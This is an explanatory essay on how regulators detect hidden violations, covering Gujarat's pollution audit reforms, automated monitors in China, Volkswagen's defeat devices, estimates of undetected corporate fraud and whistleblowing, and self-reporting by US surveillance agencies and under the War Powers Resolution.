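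The engineering colleges tested the auditors' readings with backchecks. College staff visited a plant unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. Auditors knew that the chance of a backcheck was 20 percent, but not which readings the colleges would check. Near the end of the second year, the economists also ran backchecks on some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors.

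Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit on particulates, the fine dust that comes out of a boiler's chimney. The backchecks found that only 41 percent did. Auditors reported that 73 percent of plants were between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, but the backchecks found only 19 percent in that range. An auditor can easily invent a figure just under the limit, and it is unlikely to attract attention. Across all pollutants, auditors reported that about 85 percent of readings met the limit, while the backchecks found that 56 percent did, so about 29 percent falsely showed compliance.

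Some of that gap might not be the auditors' fault. They arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters that day and switch them off before the backcheck. But this would not explain why so many readings fell just below the limit, or why auditors reported differently under the reformed system, where they also arranged visits in advance.

The reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, to roughly 5 percent of readings. Fifteen audit firms worked under both systems in the second year, and the same firm was less likely to report that a plant met the limit under the reformed system, so the improvement did not come only from honest firms replacing dishonest ones. Some false reporting continued, since auditors still put 39 percent of the reformed plants' particulate readings just under the limit, compared with 14 percent in the backchecks.

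### How the plants responded

About six months after the last audits, the economists measured pollution at the plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the reformed system, a 28 percent reduction according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* by J-PAL, the research network that ran the experiment. The board's penalties had not changed, so poor measurement had been limiting compliance.

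Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the average reduction comes from a few very dirty plants under the old system. If the highest 1 percent of readings are lowered to the reading just below them, the average reduction shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and her coauthors think the extreme readings were real, because those plants had long records of violations.

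The share of readings within the limit rose only from about 57 to 60 percent, a difference that could be chance. Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. The board's own files suggest why. When its inspectors found a plant emitting up to 1.5 times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the electricity in less than 10 percent of cases, compared with more than 70 percent for plants at more than ten times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest auditor. Better measurement enforced the limit that the board punished plants for exceeding, which was much looser than the legal one.

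The economists tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They had too few plants to try each change separately, and they doubt that some would have worked alone. A higher fee without backchecks, for example, would let an auditor keep the extra money or pass it back to the plant. Some separate evidence supports paying auditors for accuracy. Reported pollution in the reformed group had been falling through the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the new pay began. But the economists did not randomize that change, so something else that happened at the same time could explain the jump.

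They estimated that the reforms cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, though they called these figures far from definitive.

### Which reforms lasted

The board's leaders approved the new rules in 2012 but needed the High Court's permission, so the reforms did not start until January 2015. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* reported that auditors would work at randomly assigned plants and that someone would double-check their results. New software assigned the auditors, so neither plants nor officials could choose them.

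As of 2019, according to 3ie, officials were still reading the audit reports themselves and not sending anyone to double-check the measurements. A former official said that "only a few of the suggestions which were practicable were taken up". 3ie suggested that the board may have lacked money or staff, or that existing auditors may have resisted.

The random assignment lasted longer. In April 2020 the board was still assigning auditors at random for the following year, according to an order reproduced in Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020).

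Gujarat therefore kept the parts of the reform that software could run and dropped the part that required someone to visit the plant. A plant can no longer choose a lenient auditor, but it might still bribe the one assigned to it, and without backchecks nobody would notice. The experiment lasted only two years and always included backchecks, so it doesn't show whether reports stay accurate without them. Duflo and her coauthors also warned that the backcheckers might eventually collude with the auditors.

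Other states have moved more slowly. Officials in Odisha and Andhra Pradesh studied the Gujarat model but kept letting firms certify their own compliance once a year. Across northern India's heavily polluted plain, firms often hired their own auditors because the state boards couldn't do the checks themselves, according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025). Many boards also earn most of their income from issuing permits, which gives them a reason not to refuse them. In August 2025 the national government issued rules for certified auditors that provide for random assignment, as Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* reported. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argued that gaps in transparency and in the division of authority could still undermine the auditors' credibility.

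### Why more inspections did less

The board also has its own inspectors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, report that they doubled the inspection rate at a group of plants, assigning the extra visits at random, and that compliance rose only slightly.

They suggest that the extra inspections went to the wrong plants. Inspectors who choose their own targets visit the plants they suspect. Half of the plants received less than one inspection a year, while those the board expected to be dirtiest could receive ten. If 50 of 1,000 plants emitted more than ten times the limit, 100 random visits would reach about five of them, and most of the other 95 visits would find no violation or one that the board would answer with a letter. Using a model based on the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimated that inspections the board chose reduced pollution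 by three times more than the same number of random ones.

This result is consistent with the audit experiment, where random assignment helped because it stopped plants from choosing their own auditors, a choice they had used to get false reports. Random inspections instead took away the board's choice of which plants to inspect, which it had been making fairly well. The board had poor information about which plants polluted most, so accurate audits would help it choose better.

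### Monitors that report without an official

An automatic monitor that sends its readings straight to the regulator removes the auditor from the process. China's central government judged local officials partly by local air quality, yet for years it relied on readings that those officials collected. In the early 2010s it began replacing manual measurement with automatic monitors.

Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, compared readings from just before and just after each city switched to automatic monitors. The air was unlikely to change much overnight, so a sudden jump would suggest that the old readings had been too low. Reported levels of PM10, particles small enough to breathe in, rose by 35 percent at once and stayed higher. The American Economic Association puts the average increase at 28.2 micrograms per cubic meter, nearly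 twice the World Health Organization's recommended maximum for the yearly average. Readings rose in more than 70 percent of the cities, although the increase was statistically significant in only 33 of them.

In the working-paper version of their study, Greenstone and colleagues found that underreporting was greater in poorer cities. This is evidence that the new machines did not simply read higher than the old method, because a difference in equipment would not depend on a city's income. Underreporting was also greater where the air was dirtier, but that is weaker evidence, since a machine that always read a third too high would produce the same pattern.

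Online searches for face masks and air filters also rose after monitoring was automated, which suggests that people had been protecting themselves too little because the official figures had understated pollution.

Local officials can still tamper with automatic monitors if they can physically reach them. In 2016 environmental officials in Xi'an blocked the air intakes of monitors with cotton gauze to lower the readings, and a court jailed them the following year. This kind of tampering is riskier than editing a number, because it leaves physical evidence and causes an abrupt drop in the data.

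In Surat, plants that burn solid fuel have had monitors that send live readings of their particulate emissions to the regulator. J-PAL describes a later experiment with 344 of these plants. Half joined a market where plants needed permits for their emissions and could trade them, and the rest stayed under the old limits. The plants in the market cut their emissions by 20 to 30 percent relative to the others. Both groups had monitors, so the difference came from the new rules, not better measurement. Under the old limits, a moderate violation usually cost a plant nothing, but in the market every additional kilogram had a price.

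### Days when nobody measures

A true instrument records the capped quantity during the capped party's normal operations, without the party being able to tell which moments count, whereas a test records it on an occasion the party can recognize. The same device can serve as either, depending on when it runs.

Many American air monitors used to take a sample only one day in six, on a schedule that the federal government published in advance. Suppose a factory emits 40 tons on each sampled day and 100 tons on each of the other five. Its average is 90 tons a day, but an estimate from the monitor's samples would be 40. Neither more accurate equipment nor a larger penalty for exceeding the limit on a sampled day would correct this.

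In a 2021 paper in the *American Economic Review*, the economist Eric Zou compared pollution on sampled and unsampled days using satellite images, which show haze whenever skies are clear. The air over monitored areas was dirtier on unsampled days, and the gap was widest when an area risked breaking the federal standard. The gap averaged under 2 percent, so most polluters probably ignored the schedule. Local governments issued more air quality warnings on sampled days, which suggests that some officials helped to lower the readings by asking residents and businesses to pollute less.

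Officials can also switch a monitor off. In a 2021 working paper, Yingfei Mu, Edward Rubin and Zou examined a Jersey City monitor that had stopped during a 2013 traffic jam, when allies of New Jersey's governor closed lanes to the George Washington Bridge. The monitor collected a third fewer samples than usual on days when the authorities had warned of high pollution. They then tested more than 1,300 monitors nationwide and found a similar pattern in groups of monitors in 14 metropolitan areas. Some monitors may fail on hot, polluted days for technical reasons, so the pattern does not prove intent at any one site.

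### Volkswagen's cars

Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognize emissions tests. American regulators measured exhaust in a laboratory, with the car on rollers and a driver following a fixed sequence of speeds. According to the notice of violation that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued in September 2015, the cars' software detected tests from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the running time of the engine and the air pressure. The cars ran their pollution controls fully during a test but at reduced strength on the road, where they emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, gases that irritate the lungs and help form smog.

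The first of these cars went on sale in the United States in 2008, and for years no regulator noticed. In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, paid engineers at West Virginia University to drive three diesel cars with portable measuring equipment. The group expected American diesels to be clean and hoped to use the result to argue for stricter rules in Europe. Two of the cars were Volkswagens, and both met the limit in a California laboratory. On the road, one emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so meeting it was possible.

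The engineers published their results in May 2014, and California's regulator and the EPA asked Volkswagen for an explanation. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and in December it recalled about 500,000 cars for a software update. California tested the updated cars in the spring of 2015 and found that they still polluted far too much. The two agencies then refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models until it explained the difference. On September 3, 2015, about seven years after the first sales and 16 months after the engineers published their results, Volkswagen admitted that it had installed the software.

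The cars would have passed every laboratory test, so in terms of deterrence theory, the probability of detection was close to zero however often regulators tested. Large penalties did not make up for this, even though Volkswagen could afford them. Its penalties and settlements in the United States eventually came to more than $20 billion. The threat of refusing to approve new models finally produced an admission. Like the Federal Reserve's limit on Wells Fargo, a refusal would have cost the company more with every month of delay.

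Since 2017 the European Union has also required new models to pass a test on ordinary roads, although at first it allowed them to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit. A car could in principle recognize this test too, for example from the weight of the equipment or the driving style the rules require. Roadside sensors that read the exhaust of passing cars give the software much less to recognize. Each reading lasts less than a second, so officials need many readings to judge a model.

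## Hidden corporate fraud and the people who report it

Volkswagen's cheating came to light because a few engineers happened to test two of its cars on the road. Nobody knows how many similar schemes have stayed hidden, but three economists have found a way to estimate how much corporate fraud goes undetected.

### Arthur Andersen's former clients

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited about one in five large listed companies in the United States, including the energy company Enron. When Enron's false accounts were exposed in late 2001, Andersen collapsed too, and its clients had to find new auditors, who feared taking on another Enron. Journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) searched Andersen's former clients for the next scandal.

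Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, treated the scrutiny of former Andersen clients as a natural experiment. They compared 353 of these clients with 2,404 other American companies, all with assets above $750 million, and counted only frauds that began before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. The managers responsible could not have foreseen Andersen's collapse, so the scrutiny could expose these frauds but not deter them.

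Let f be the share of firms committing fraud and p the chance that a fraud comes to light in normal times. The share of firms caught is then f × p. If the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud at the former Andersen clients, the share caught there was f. Dividing the first share by the second gives p:

p = share of other firms caught ÷ share of former Andersen clients caught

The economists did this for four kinds of misconduct. The counts below follow from their published totals and ratios.

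| Misconduct | Former Andersen clients caught | Other firms caught | Estimate of p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud that an auditor exposed | 7 (2.0 percent) | 14 (0.6 percent) | 0.29 |
| False accounts that the firm had to restate, leaving out clerical errors | 51 (14.4 percent) | 117 (4.9 percent) | 0.34 |
| Securities fraud alleged in shareholder lawsuits | 15 (4.2 percent) | 48 (2.0 percent) | 0.47 |
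| Accounting misconduct that led to federal enforcement | 13 (3.7 percent) | 46 (1.9 percent) | 0.52 |

The economists based their main estimate on the first two kinds because new auditors were best placed to find them. They estimated p at 0.33 (95 percent confidence interval 0.24 to 0.45), so about two frauds in three stay hidden.

In an average year from 1998 to 2005, 3.4 percent of large firms were committing securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing by an estimated detection rate of 0.33 gives a true share of about 10 percent, with an interval from 7 to 14 percent. The 3.4 percent comes from shareholder lawsuits, and the detection rate for those lawsuits, 0.47, would put the share at about 7 percent. The economists preferred 0.33 because even a zealous new auditor would probably miss frauds that leave the accounts correct, such as concealing that profits came from price fixing.

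### How far to trust the estimate

The main assumption is that the scrutiny exposed every fraud. If it caught only 80 percent of them, for example, p would be about 0.27 instead of a higher figure, and about 13 percent of firms would be committing fraud. The economists therefore describe 10 percent as a lower bound.

The method also assumes that Andersen's clients were no more fraudulent than other firms to begin with. They did no worse than other firms on eight measures of actual or suspected misreporting from 1998 to 2000, which supports the assumption despite the Enron case. The difference in detection also mostly disappeared in 2004 to 2006, once the scrutiny had faded. Former Andersen clients did not have fewer discoveries than other firms in those years, as they should have if the new auditors had merely found frauds earlier than others would have.

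Some errors could instead make hidden misconduct look more common than it is. For example, a nervous new auditor might insist on restating a debatable figure that another auditor would have accepted. The estimates also rest on few cases. With five auditor-exposed frauds among the former Andersen clients instead of seven, the first estimate of p would be 0.41. All of these frauds are alleged, because the companies settled before any court ruled on intent.

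Estimates of prevalence from other methods range from about 10 to 18 percent, and one model's estimate of the share of chief executives who manipulate their accounts is 73 percent. These figures depend heavily on what counts as fraud. Still, if the chance of being caught is one in three, Becker's condition requires a penalty of at least three times the gain. A company that is caught loses about a quarter of its market value, by one estimate, but the managers who decide to commit the fraud may own few of its shares.

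### Who uncovers fraud

In an earlier paper, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), the same economists, Dyck, Morse and Zingales, examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, reading about 800 news articles on each. The company's own managers or directors revealed the fraud in 64 cases, and outsiders or ordinary employees revealed it in the other 152.

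| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17 percent |
| Short sellers | 14.5 percent |
| Financial analysts | About 14 percent |
| Journalists | 13 percent |
| Industry regulators, such as those for drugs or aviation | 13 percent |
| Auditors | 10.5 percent |
| The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 7 percent |
| Shareholders | 3 percent |
| Law firms | 3 percent |

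The SEC, whose job is to police securities fraud, found less of it than journalists did. When the economists gave more weight to frauds with larger settlements and fines, the journalists' share rose to 24 percent. They credited whoever started the exposure, so for Enron they named the Texas edition of *The Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee the press calls the whistleblower. If an employee secretly tipped off a reporter, the fraud would count as a journalist's discovery, so the employees' share may be too low.

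Auditors see a company's books, but they had little to gain from exposing a fraud. Half of those who did lost the client within about a year, compared with about 15 percent of auditors when someone else exposed the client's fraud. Like the auditors in Gujarat, they worked for the firm they were checking. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave the choice of auditor to independent directors, and auditors' share of fraud discoveries then rose from 6 to 24 percent. Congress changed many other rules at the same time, and some of the increase may come from the new auditors of Andersen's old clients.

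Employees who exposed fraud fared worse than journalists who did. In 37 percent of the 27 cases that employees exposed, the whistleblower stayed anonymous (the study's introduction gives the figure as 45 percent). Of those whose names became known, 82 percent said that they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had had their duties changed significantly. Some moved to another town to escape harassment. People who expected the worst treatment probably kept quiet, so the typical employee may be treated even worse for reporting fraud. Of 17 journalists who exposed a fraud, none was demoted within a year, compared with 12 percent of similar colleagues.

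The same act of 2002 also protected employees who report fraud, but their share of discoveries fell from 18 to 13 percent. Because the shares add up to 100, the auditors' gain would by itself have cut the employees' share to about 15 percent, so the fall is weaker evidence against legal protection than it looks.

### Rewards and protection

Money seems to have made more difference. Under the False Claims Act, someone who exposes fraud against the federal government can receive 15 to 30 percent of the money the government recovers. Such claims are most common in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care and 14 percent in other industries. The gap remained after the economists adjusted for how heavily an industry is regulated and how hierarchical its firms are. Health care may differ in ways they could not measure, but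 the gap is so large that it is hard to attribute entirely to those differences.

Since 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act has extended rewards to securities fraud in general. If a tip leads to SEC sanctions of more than $1 million, the whistleblower receives between 10 and 30 percent of the money collected. The award therefore depends on the offender's ability to pay. In fiscal year 2025 one whistleblower's information greatly advanced an investigation, but the SEC had collected nothing by the time of its order, so it paid no award.

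Employees who suffer retaliation have two main remedies under federal securities law. Sarbanes-Oxley lets them seek their old job and lost pay through a complaint to the Labor Department. Dodd-Frank lets them sue for double the lost pay, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that this covers only people who had reported to the SEC. A whistleblower may stay anonymous by filing an SEC tip through a lawyer.

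The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal year 2025 and awarded more than $60 million to 48 people, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). A year earlier it had awarded over $255 million to 47 people, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024). A few very large awards can swing the total, so the drop alone does not show that the program is failing. But the SEC then rejected all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal year 2026, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. Wang's *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* (2026) found that total payouts later in the year were slightly ahead of 2025, but the average award was the lowest ever.

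The average award matters to someone deciding whether to report fraud. Suppose an accountant who reports has an 82 percent chance of being pushed out by her employer, which would cost her $300,000. Her expected loss is $246,000. In fiscal year 2025 the SEC granted awards to 48 people and denied them to 275, so assume she has a 15 percent chance of an award. At that year's average of about $1.25 million, her expected award is about $190,000, which is less than her expected loss. At the previous year's average of $5.4 million, it is about $810,000. Both estimates of her award are optimistic, since most tips never lead to a case in which anyone can claim one.

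### Whether tips raise penalties or deter fraud

In a 2018 paper in the *Journal of Accounting Research*, Andrew Call, Gerald Martin, Nathan Sharp and Jaron Wilde matched government records of employees' allegations with enforcement actions for false accounts. Cases with a whistleblower began sooner and ended in larger penalties and longer prison sentences for executives. Tips may have given prosecutors better evidence, but employees may also be more likely to report the worst frauds, and this kind of comparison can't fully separate the two explanations.

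In a 2017 study, Wilde compared firms whose employees had alleged financial misconduct with similar firms whose employees had not. He found that misreporting fell at the accused firms and stayed lower for at least two years. The firms may have feared another whistleblower, or they may have replaced the managers responsible.

Philip Berger and Heemin Lee tested the SEC's reward program in 2022. The program, created by Dodd-Frank, applied to every listed company at once, which left no obvious comparison group. But some states already rewarded tips about fraud against the state, and those laws could cover a company if a state pension fund owned its shares. Berger and Lee used these companies as the comparison because the new program changed less for them. Accounting fraud fell more at the companies that no state law had covered. This is the best of the three designs for judging rewards, although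 any measure of fraud misses cases that neither come to light nor leave traces in the accounts.

### What a tip depends on

A tip requires an insider who knows about the fraud and isn't sharing in it. Bernard Madoff, who ran a huge investment fraud, paid employees lavishly for their silence. The Japanese company Olympus hid a $730 million loss for about 20 years, partly through acquisitions that made no business sense. When its chief executive, Michael Woodford, asked about the acquisitions in 2011, the board fired him, and he took his documents to a newspaper.

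The insider must also be able to afford to lose the job. Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos found in a 2021 study that employees filed more workplace safety complaints after their state raised unemployment benefits. Employees who report fraud rather than safety problems have the same fear of losing their income.

Finally, someone has to receive the tip and act on it. The SEC received six substantive complaints about Madoff but failed to stop him, so the weak stage in that case was the decision to act rather than detection. Reporting is even harder when the government is the offender, which is one reason secret state surveillance has come to light through leaks to the press.

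Rewards can also attract false tips. Two people sent about 12,000 of the 27,000 tips the SEC received in fiscal year 2025. Suppose one in 100 of the other 15,000 is sound, and reviewers correctly flag 90 percent of the sound tips but also flag 5 percent of the rest. They would flag 135 sound tips and about 740 worthless ones, so investigators would waste most of their time. The SEC may bar anyone who makes three frivolous award claims, and it barred five people that year, but the rule doesn't stop people from sending bad tips without claiming an award.

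Paying tipsters only when their cases succeed gives them a reason to be accurate. Dyck and colleagues found that weak shareholder lawsuits were less common in health care than in other industries, even though health care offers tipsters larger rewards. Their figures cover only lawsuits, though, so they are little help in estimating how many worthless tips officials had to read.

### Employees of AI companies

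Employees of AI companies had only patchy protection in the United States in late 2026. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, point out that general whistleblower laws usually cover reports of lawbreaking, but many of the risks that worry AI researchers involve no lawbreaking. In 2024, they write, the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million of equity at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, which backed down after press coverage. California's AI safety law, in force since January 2026, protects employees who report catastrophic dangers only if their job includes assessing or managing critical safety risks. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, traced that narrow coverage to late amendments. New York's attorney general has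 opened a confidential portal for AI workers, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push*. The state's RAISE Act, which will require large developers to report safety incidents, takes effect on January 1, 2027. A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover current and former employees and contractors who report serious dangers as well as violations. Senator Chuck Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent in September, but it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Congress was also considering a package that would replace the AI safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

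## Surveillance and war powers that governments report on themselves

Employees and journalists can expose a company's fraud partly because regulators and courts can punish it. When a government exceeds its powers, its agencies hold the records and often decide what others may see. In the 1970s, after secret spying and bombing became public, Congress tried to limit surveillance and war by making the executive branch report on itself.

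### How the surveillance court learns of breaches

Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in 1978 to rule on requests to spy on suspected foreign agents inside the United States. Its judges meet in secret and usually hear only from the government. Since 2008 they have also approved whole programs under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which lets agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American phone and internet companies. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the judges review the procedures for choosing targets and searching the results, and may approve them for up to a year. The agencies then pick the targets themselves. They had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

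The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has no investigators. Its rules require the government to tell it promptly when an agency has gone beyond an order, and in practice Justice Department lawyers review the agencies' work and send the notices. Reggie Walton, then the presiding judge, told The Washington Post in August 2013 that the court was "forced to rely upon the accuracy of the information that is provided" to it. He added that other courts are in the same position when they enforce their orders. That is only partly true, because in an ordinary case the other side has a strong reason to expose a breach, whereas people under secret surveillance don't know there is anything to complain about.

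Kaplow and Shavell's model predicts that offenders stay silent when nobody else is likely to find out. Government lawyers still notify judges of breaches, probably because the lawyers did not commit the breaches themselves and will need the judges to believe them in the future. But they can report only what they find or what the agencies tell them.

### The telephone alert list

In May 2006 the court allowed the National Security Agency (NSA) to collect records of nearly all calls handled by certain American phone companies. The records showed who called whom and when, but not what they said. Because most of the callers were under no suspicion, the court let analysts search the archive only for numbers they had a reasonable, articulable suspicion were linked to terrorism.

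The NSA also kept an alert list of phone numbers, which its computers compared with the new records every day. The agency told the court in its reports that every number on the list had met the suspicion standard. In January 2009 Justice Department lawyers learned at an NSA briefing that this was wrong, and they told the court within about a week. Of the 17,835 numbers then on the list, 1,935, or about one in nine, had met the standard. The court had renewed the program every few months for more than two and a half years based on this false description.

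The NSA said its staff had thought the standard applied only to the stored archive, not to records as they came in, and that no single person had a complete technical understanding of the system. Walton, who handled the case, called the agency's reading of the orders illogical. In March 2009 he wrote that the government had violated the suspicion requirement so often that the requirement had "never functioned effectively". He let the collection continue but required the NSA to get the court's approval for each search, except in an emergency. The agency regained the right to approve its own searches that September.

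Walton restricted the NSA about six weeks after he learned of the problem, so the main obstacle to enforcement had been poor information. Larger penalties would have done little to improve compliance at an agency that had misunderstood its own system. Still, Walton was lenient in not ending the program. The problem also recurred, and in 2011 another judge, John Bates, complained that the government had disclosed a substantial misrepresentation about a major collection program for the third time in less than three years.

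### What outsiders added

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, gave journalists a court order that required a Verizon company to hand over its customers' call records every day. The court had authorized the program, and Snowden's disclosure showed the public how broadly the judges had interpreted a law that let the government obtain records "relevant" to an investigation.

He also disclosed an internal NSA audit that had counted 2,776 violations of privacy rules in a year at the agency's main facilities. Many were mistakes such as mistyped numbers, and a high count can mean that an agency looks carefully for its own errors. The Senate Intelligence Committee was meant to judge whether that was so, but its chair, Senator Dianne Feinstein, did not receive a copy of the audit until The Washington Post asked her staff about it.

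The disclosures also let ordinary courts rule on surveillance. In February 2013 the Supreme Court had dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the plaintiffs could not show that the government had intercepted their messages. After the Verizon order became public, the American Civil Liberties Union could show that the government was collecting its call records. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the law had never authorized the program, and Congress ended it that year. Snowden revealed much else, including spying on foreign governments, and officials said he had seriously damaged national security. The United States charged him with espionage, and he has lived in Russia since.

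The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a five-member federal agency whose staff can read classified files, reviewed the telephone program after the leaks. In January 2014 a majority concluded that the program had no sound legal basis. The board found no case in which it had made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation. The board cannot order an agency to do anything, but it can find out how useful a program has been, which is hard for a judge who hears only from the government.

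Inspectors general, who audit agencies from within, can check paperwork that judges have to take on trust. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the four applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. Judges had approved all four, the first about three years earlier, so the findings came too late to protect Page.

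*The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, an essay by the pseudonymous Locke Step, applies this lesson to Section 702. When agencies collect a foreigner's messages, they also collect any exchanged with an American, and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) can search for that American without a warrant. The essay argues that auditors could count the errors in the Page case because someone had sworn to a written application, whereas a search leaves only a log entry. That is a good argument for a warrant rule, though the Page case also shows that a judge can miss errors when one side supplies all the facts.

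### Searches that nobody logged

FBI searches for Americans' messages fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. Congress tightened the rules in 2024, after the surveillance court found hundreds of thousands of improper searches, some for protesters and political donors. Goitein (2026), who studies surveillance at the Brennan Center, told Congress that the true number may be much higher than the official one because the FBI has not tracked all its searches.

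The court reportedly found the same kind of gap. On March 17, 2026, it objected to filters that let analysts narrow results to one American's messages without the approvals and records the law requires, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. The court ordered changes to the filters but approved another year of collection. The government is reportedly appealing.

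Eight days after the ruling, officials issued a fact sheet that put the FBI's compliance at 98.9 percent. An audit of logged searches can't detect unlogged ones. Suppose an agency logs 7,400 searches and 98.9 percent of them follow the rules. If its staff ran another 2,000 through a filter without approval or records, the true compliance rate would be 78 percent, but an accurate audit of the log would still report 98.9 percent. Critics quoted in Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* say that the filtered searches escaped both the audits and the annual count. Nobody has published how many there were.

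The law gave the government until September 13 to publish the ruling or a summary of its legal conclusions. It missed the deadline, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center has sued, according to PPC Land's *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues*. The judges received the information about the filters, but most of the public debate rests on press accounts of a ruling that few people have read.

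### The law and its overseers in December 2026

Section 702 expired on June 12. That month, Democrats refused to extend it while Bill Pulte, a housing official loyal to President Trump, was acting director of national intelligence. Nineteen Republicans also voted against an extension, which failed in the House by 198 to 218. The court's approval is still in force until March 17, 2027, and the court can enforce it. Jay Clayton, the current director, testified in November that the lapse had caused no substantial drop in collection, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*

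Clayton still wants a renewal soon because he fears companies will stop cooperating. He and two other senior officials asked Congress to act by December 9, possibly by adding a Section 702 renewal to the annual defense bill. Civil liberties groups oppose using the defense bill because it would leave no separate vote on a warrant rule. Officials say a warrant is legally unnecessary and would be too cumbersome, according to WSOC-TV's *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire*. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Jim Himes, who is expected to lead the House Intelligence Committee from January, supports a quick renewal, while Senator Ron Wyden wants major reforms first. Congress had not settled the matter in early December.

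The privacy board has been short of members since early 2025, when Trump removed its Democrats and left one Republican, Beth Williams. Like the Federal Election Commission, the board lost its quorum, so it could not open or close projects, although its staff could continue earlier ones, according to The Record. In April 2026 the staff published a study of Section 702, which Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) described as largely favorable. According to a summary on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), using a filtering tool now counts as several separate searches and leaves a record. That may be true of one tool while the court's objections concern others, but outsiders can't check without the ruling.

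Two of the removed members sued, alleging that the only purpose of the removals was to deny the board a quorum and keep Congress and the public uninformed, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. The White House says that the Constitution lets the president remove people who exercise his authority. Walton, the judge from the alert list affair, ruled for the two members in 2025. An appeals court heard the case in November 2026, and the Supreme Court's recent decision on presidential removals strengthens the government's position. Whatever the motive, the government can now report on Section 702 with little risk that the board will contradict it.

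### The 60-day clock

A war is much harder to hide than a database search, but the United States bombed Cambodia in secret from 1969. Military Times' *A history of the War Powers Resolution* (2026) traces the law to that campaign. Congress passed the law in 1973 over President Nixon's veto.

The president must report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities without a declaration of war. Within 60 days after he submits the report or was required to submit it, whichever comes first, he "shall terminate any use" of those forces unless Congress has authorized it. He may take up to 30 more days if the troops need the time to withdraw safely. Congress designed the deadline to work without a vote, so the war would have to end if members did nothing, much as the limit on Wells Fargo's size stayed in place until the Federal Reserve lifted it.

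The War Powers Resolution requires reports on three kinds of deployment, but only actual or imminent hostilities start its 60-day clock. Presidents therefore rarely say which kind they are reporting. They describe the report as "consistent with" the resolution rather than required by it. Of well over 100 reports before 2025, only one cited the hostilities clause. Gerald Ford submitted it in 1975, after an operation to rescue a captured ship had ended. Omitting the citation doesn't legally prevent the clock from starting, because the 60 days can also run from the date a report was due. But someone then has to establish that hostilities began, and the resolution doesn't define "hostilities".

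In 2011 American forces took part in the bombing of Libya for more than 60 days. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, argued that this did not amount to hostilities because the mission was limited, no American ground troops were fighting, and Libyan forces could hardly shoot back. In 1999 Bill Clinton's lawyers had argued that Congress authorized the 78-day bombing campaign over Kosovo by funding it, although the War Powers Resolution says that funding alone doesn't count as authorization.

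### Five operations in 2025 and 2026

| Operation | End of the 60 days | The administration's position | Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes on the Houthi movement in Yemen, March 15 to May 6, 2025 | Not reached; a truce came after 52 days | The campaign had ended | Passed nothing |
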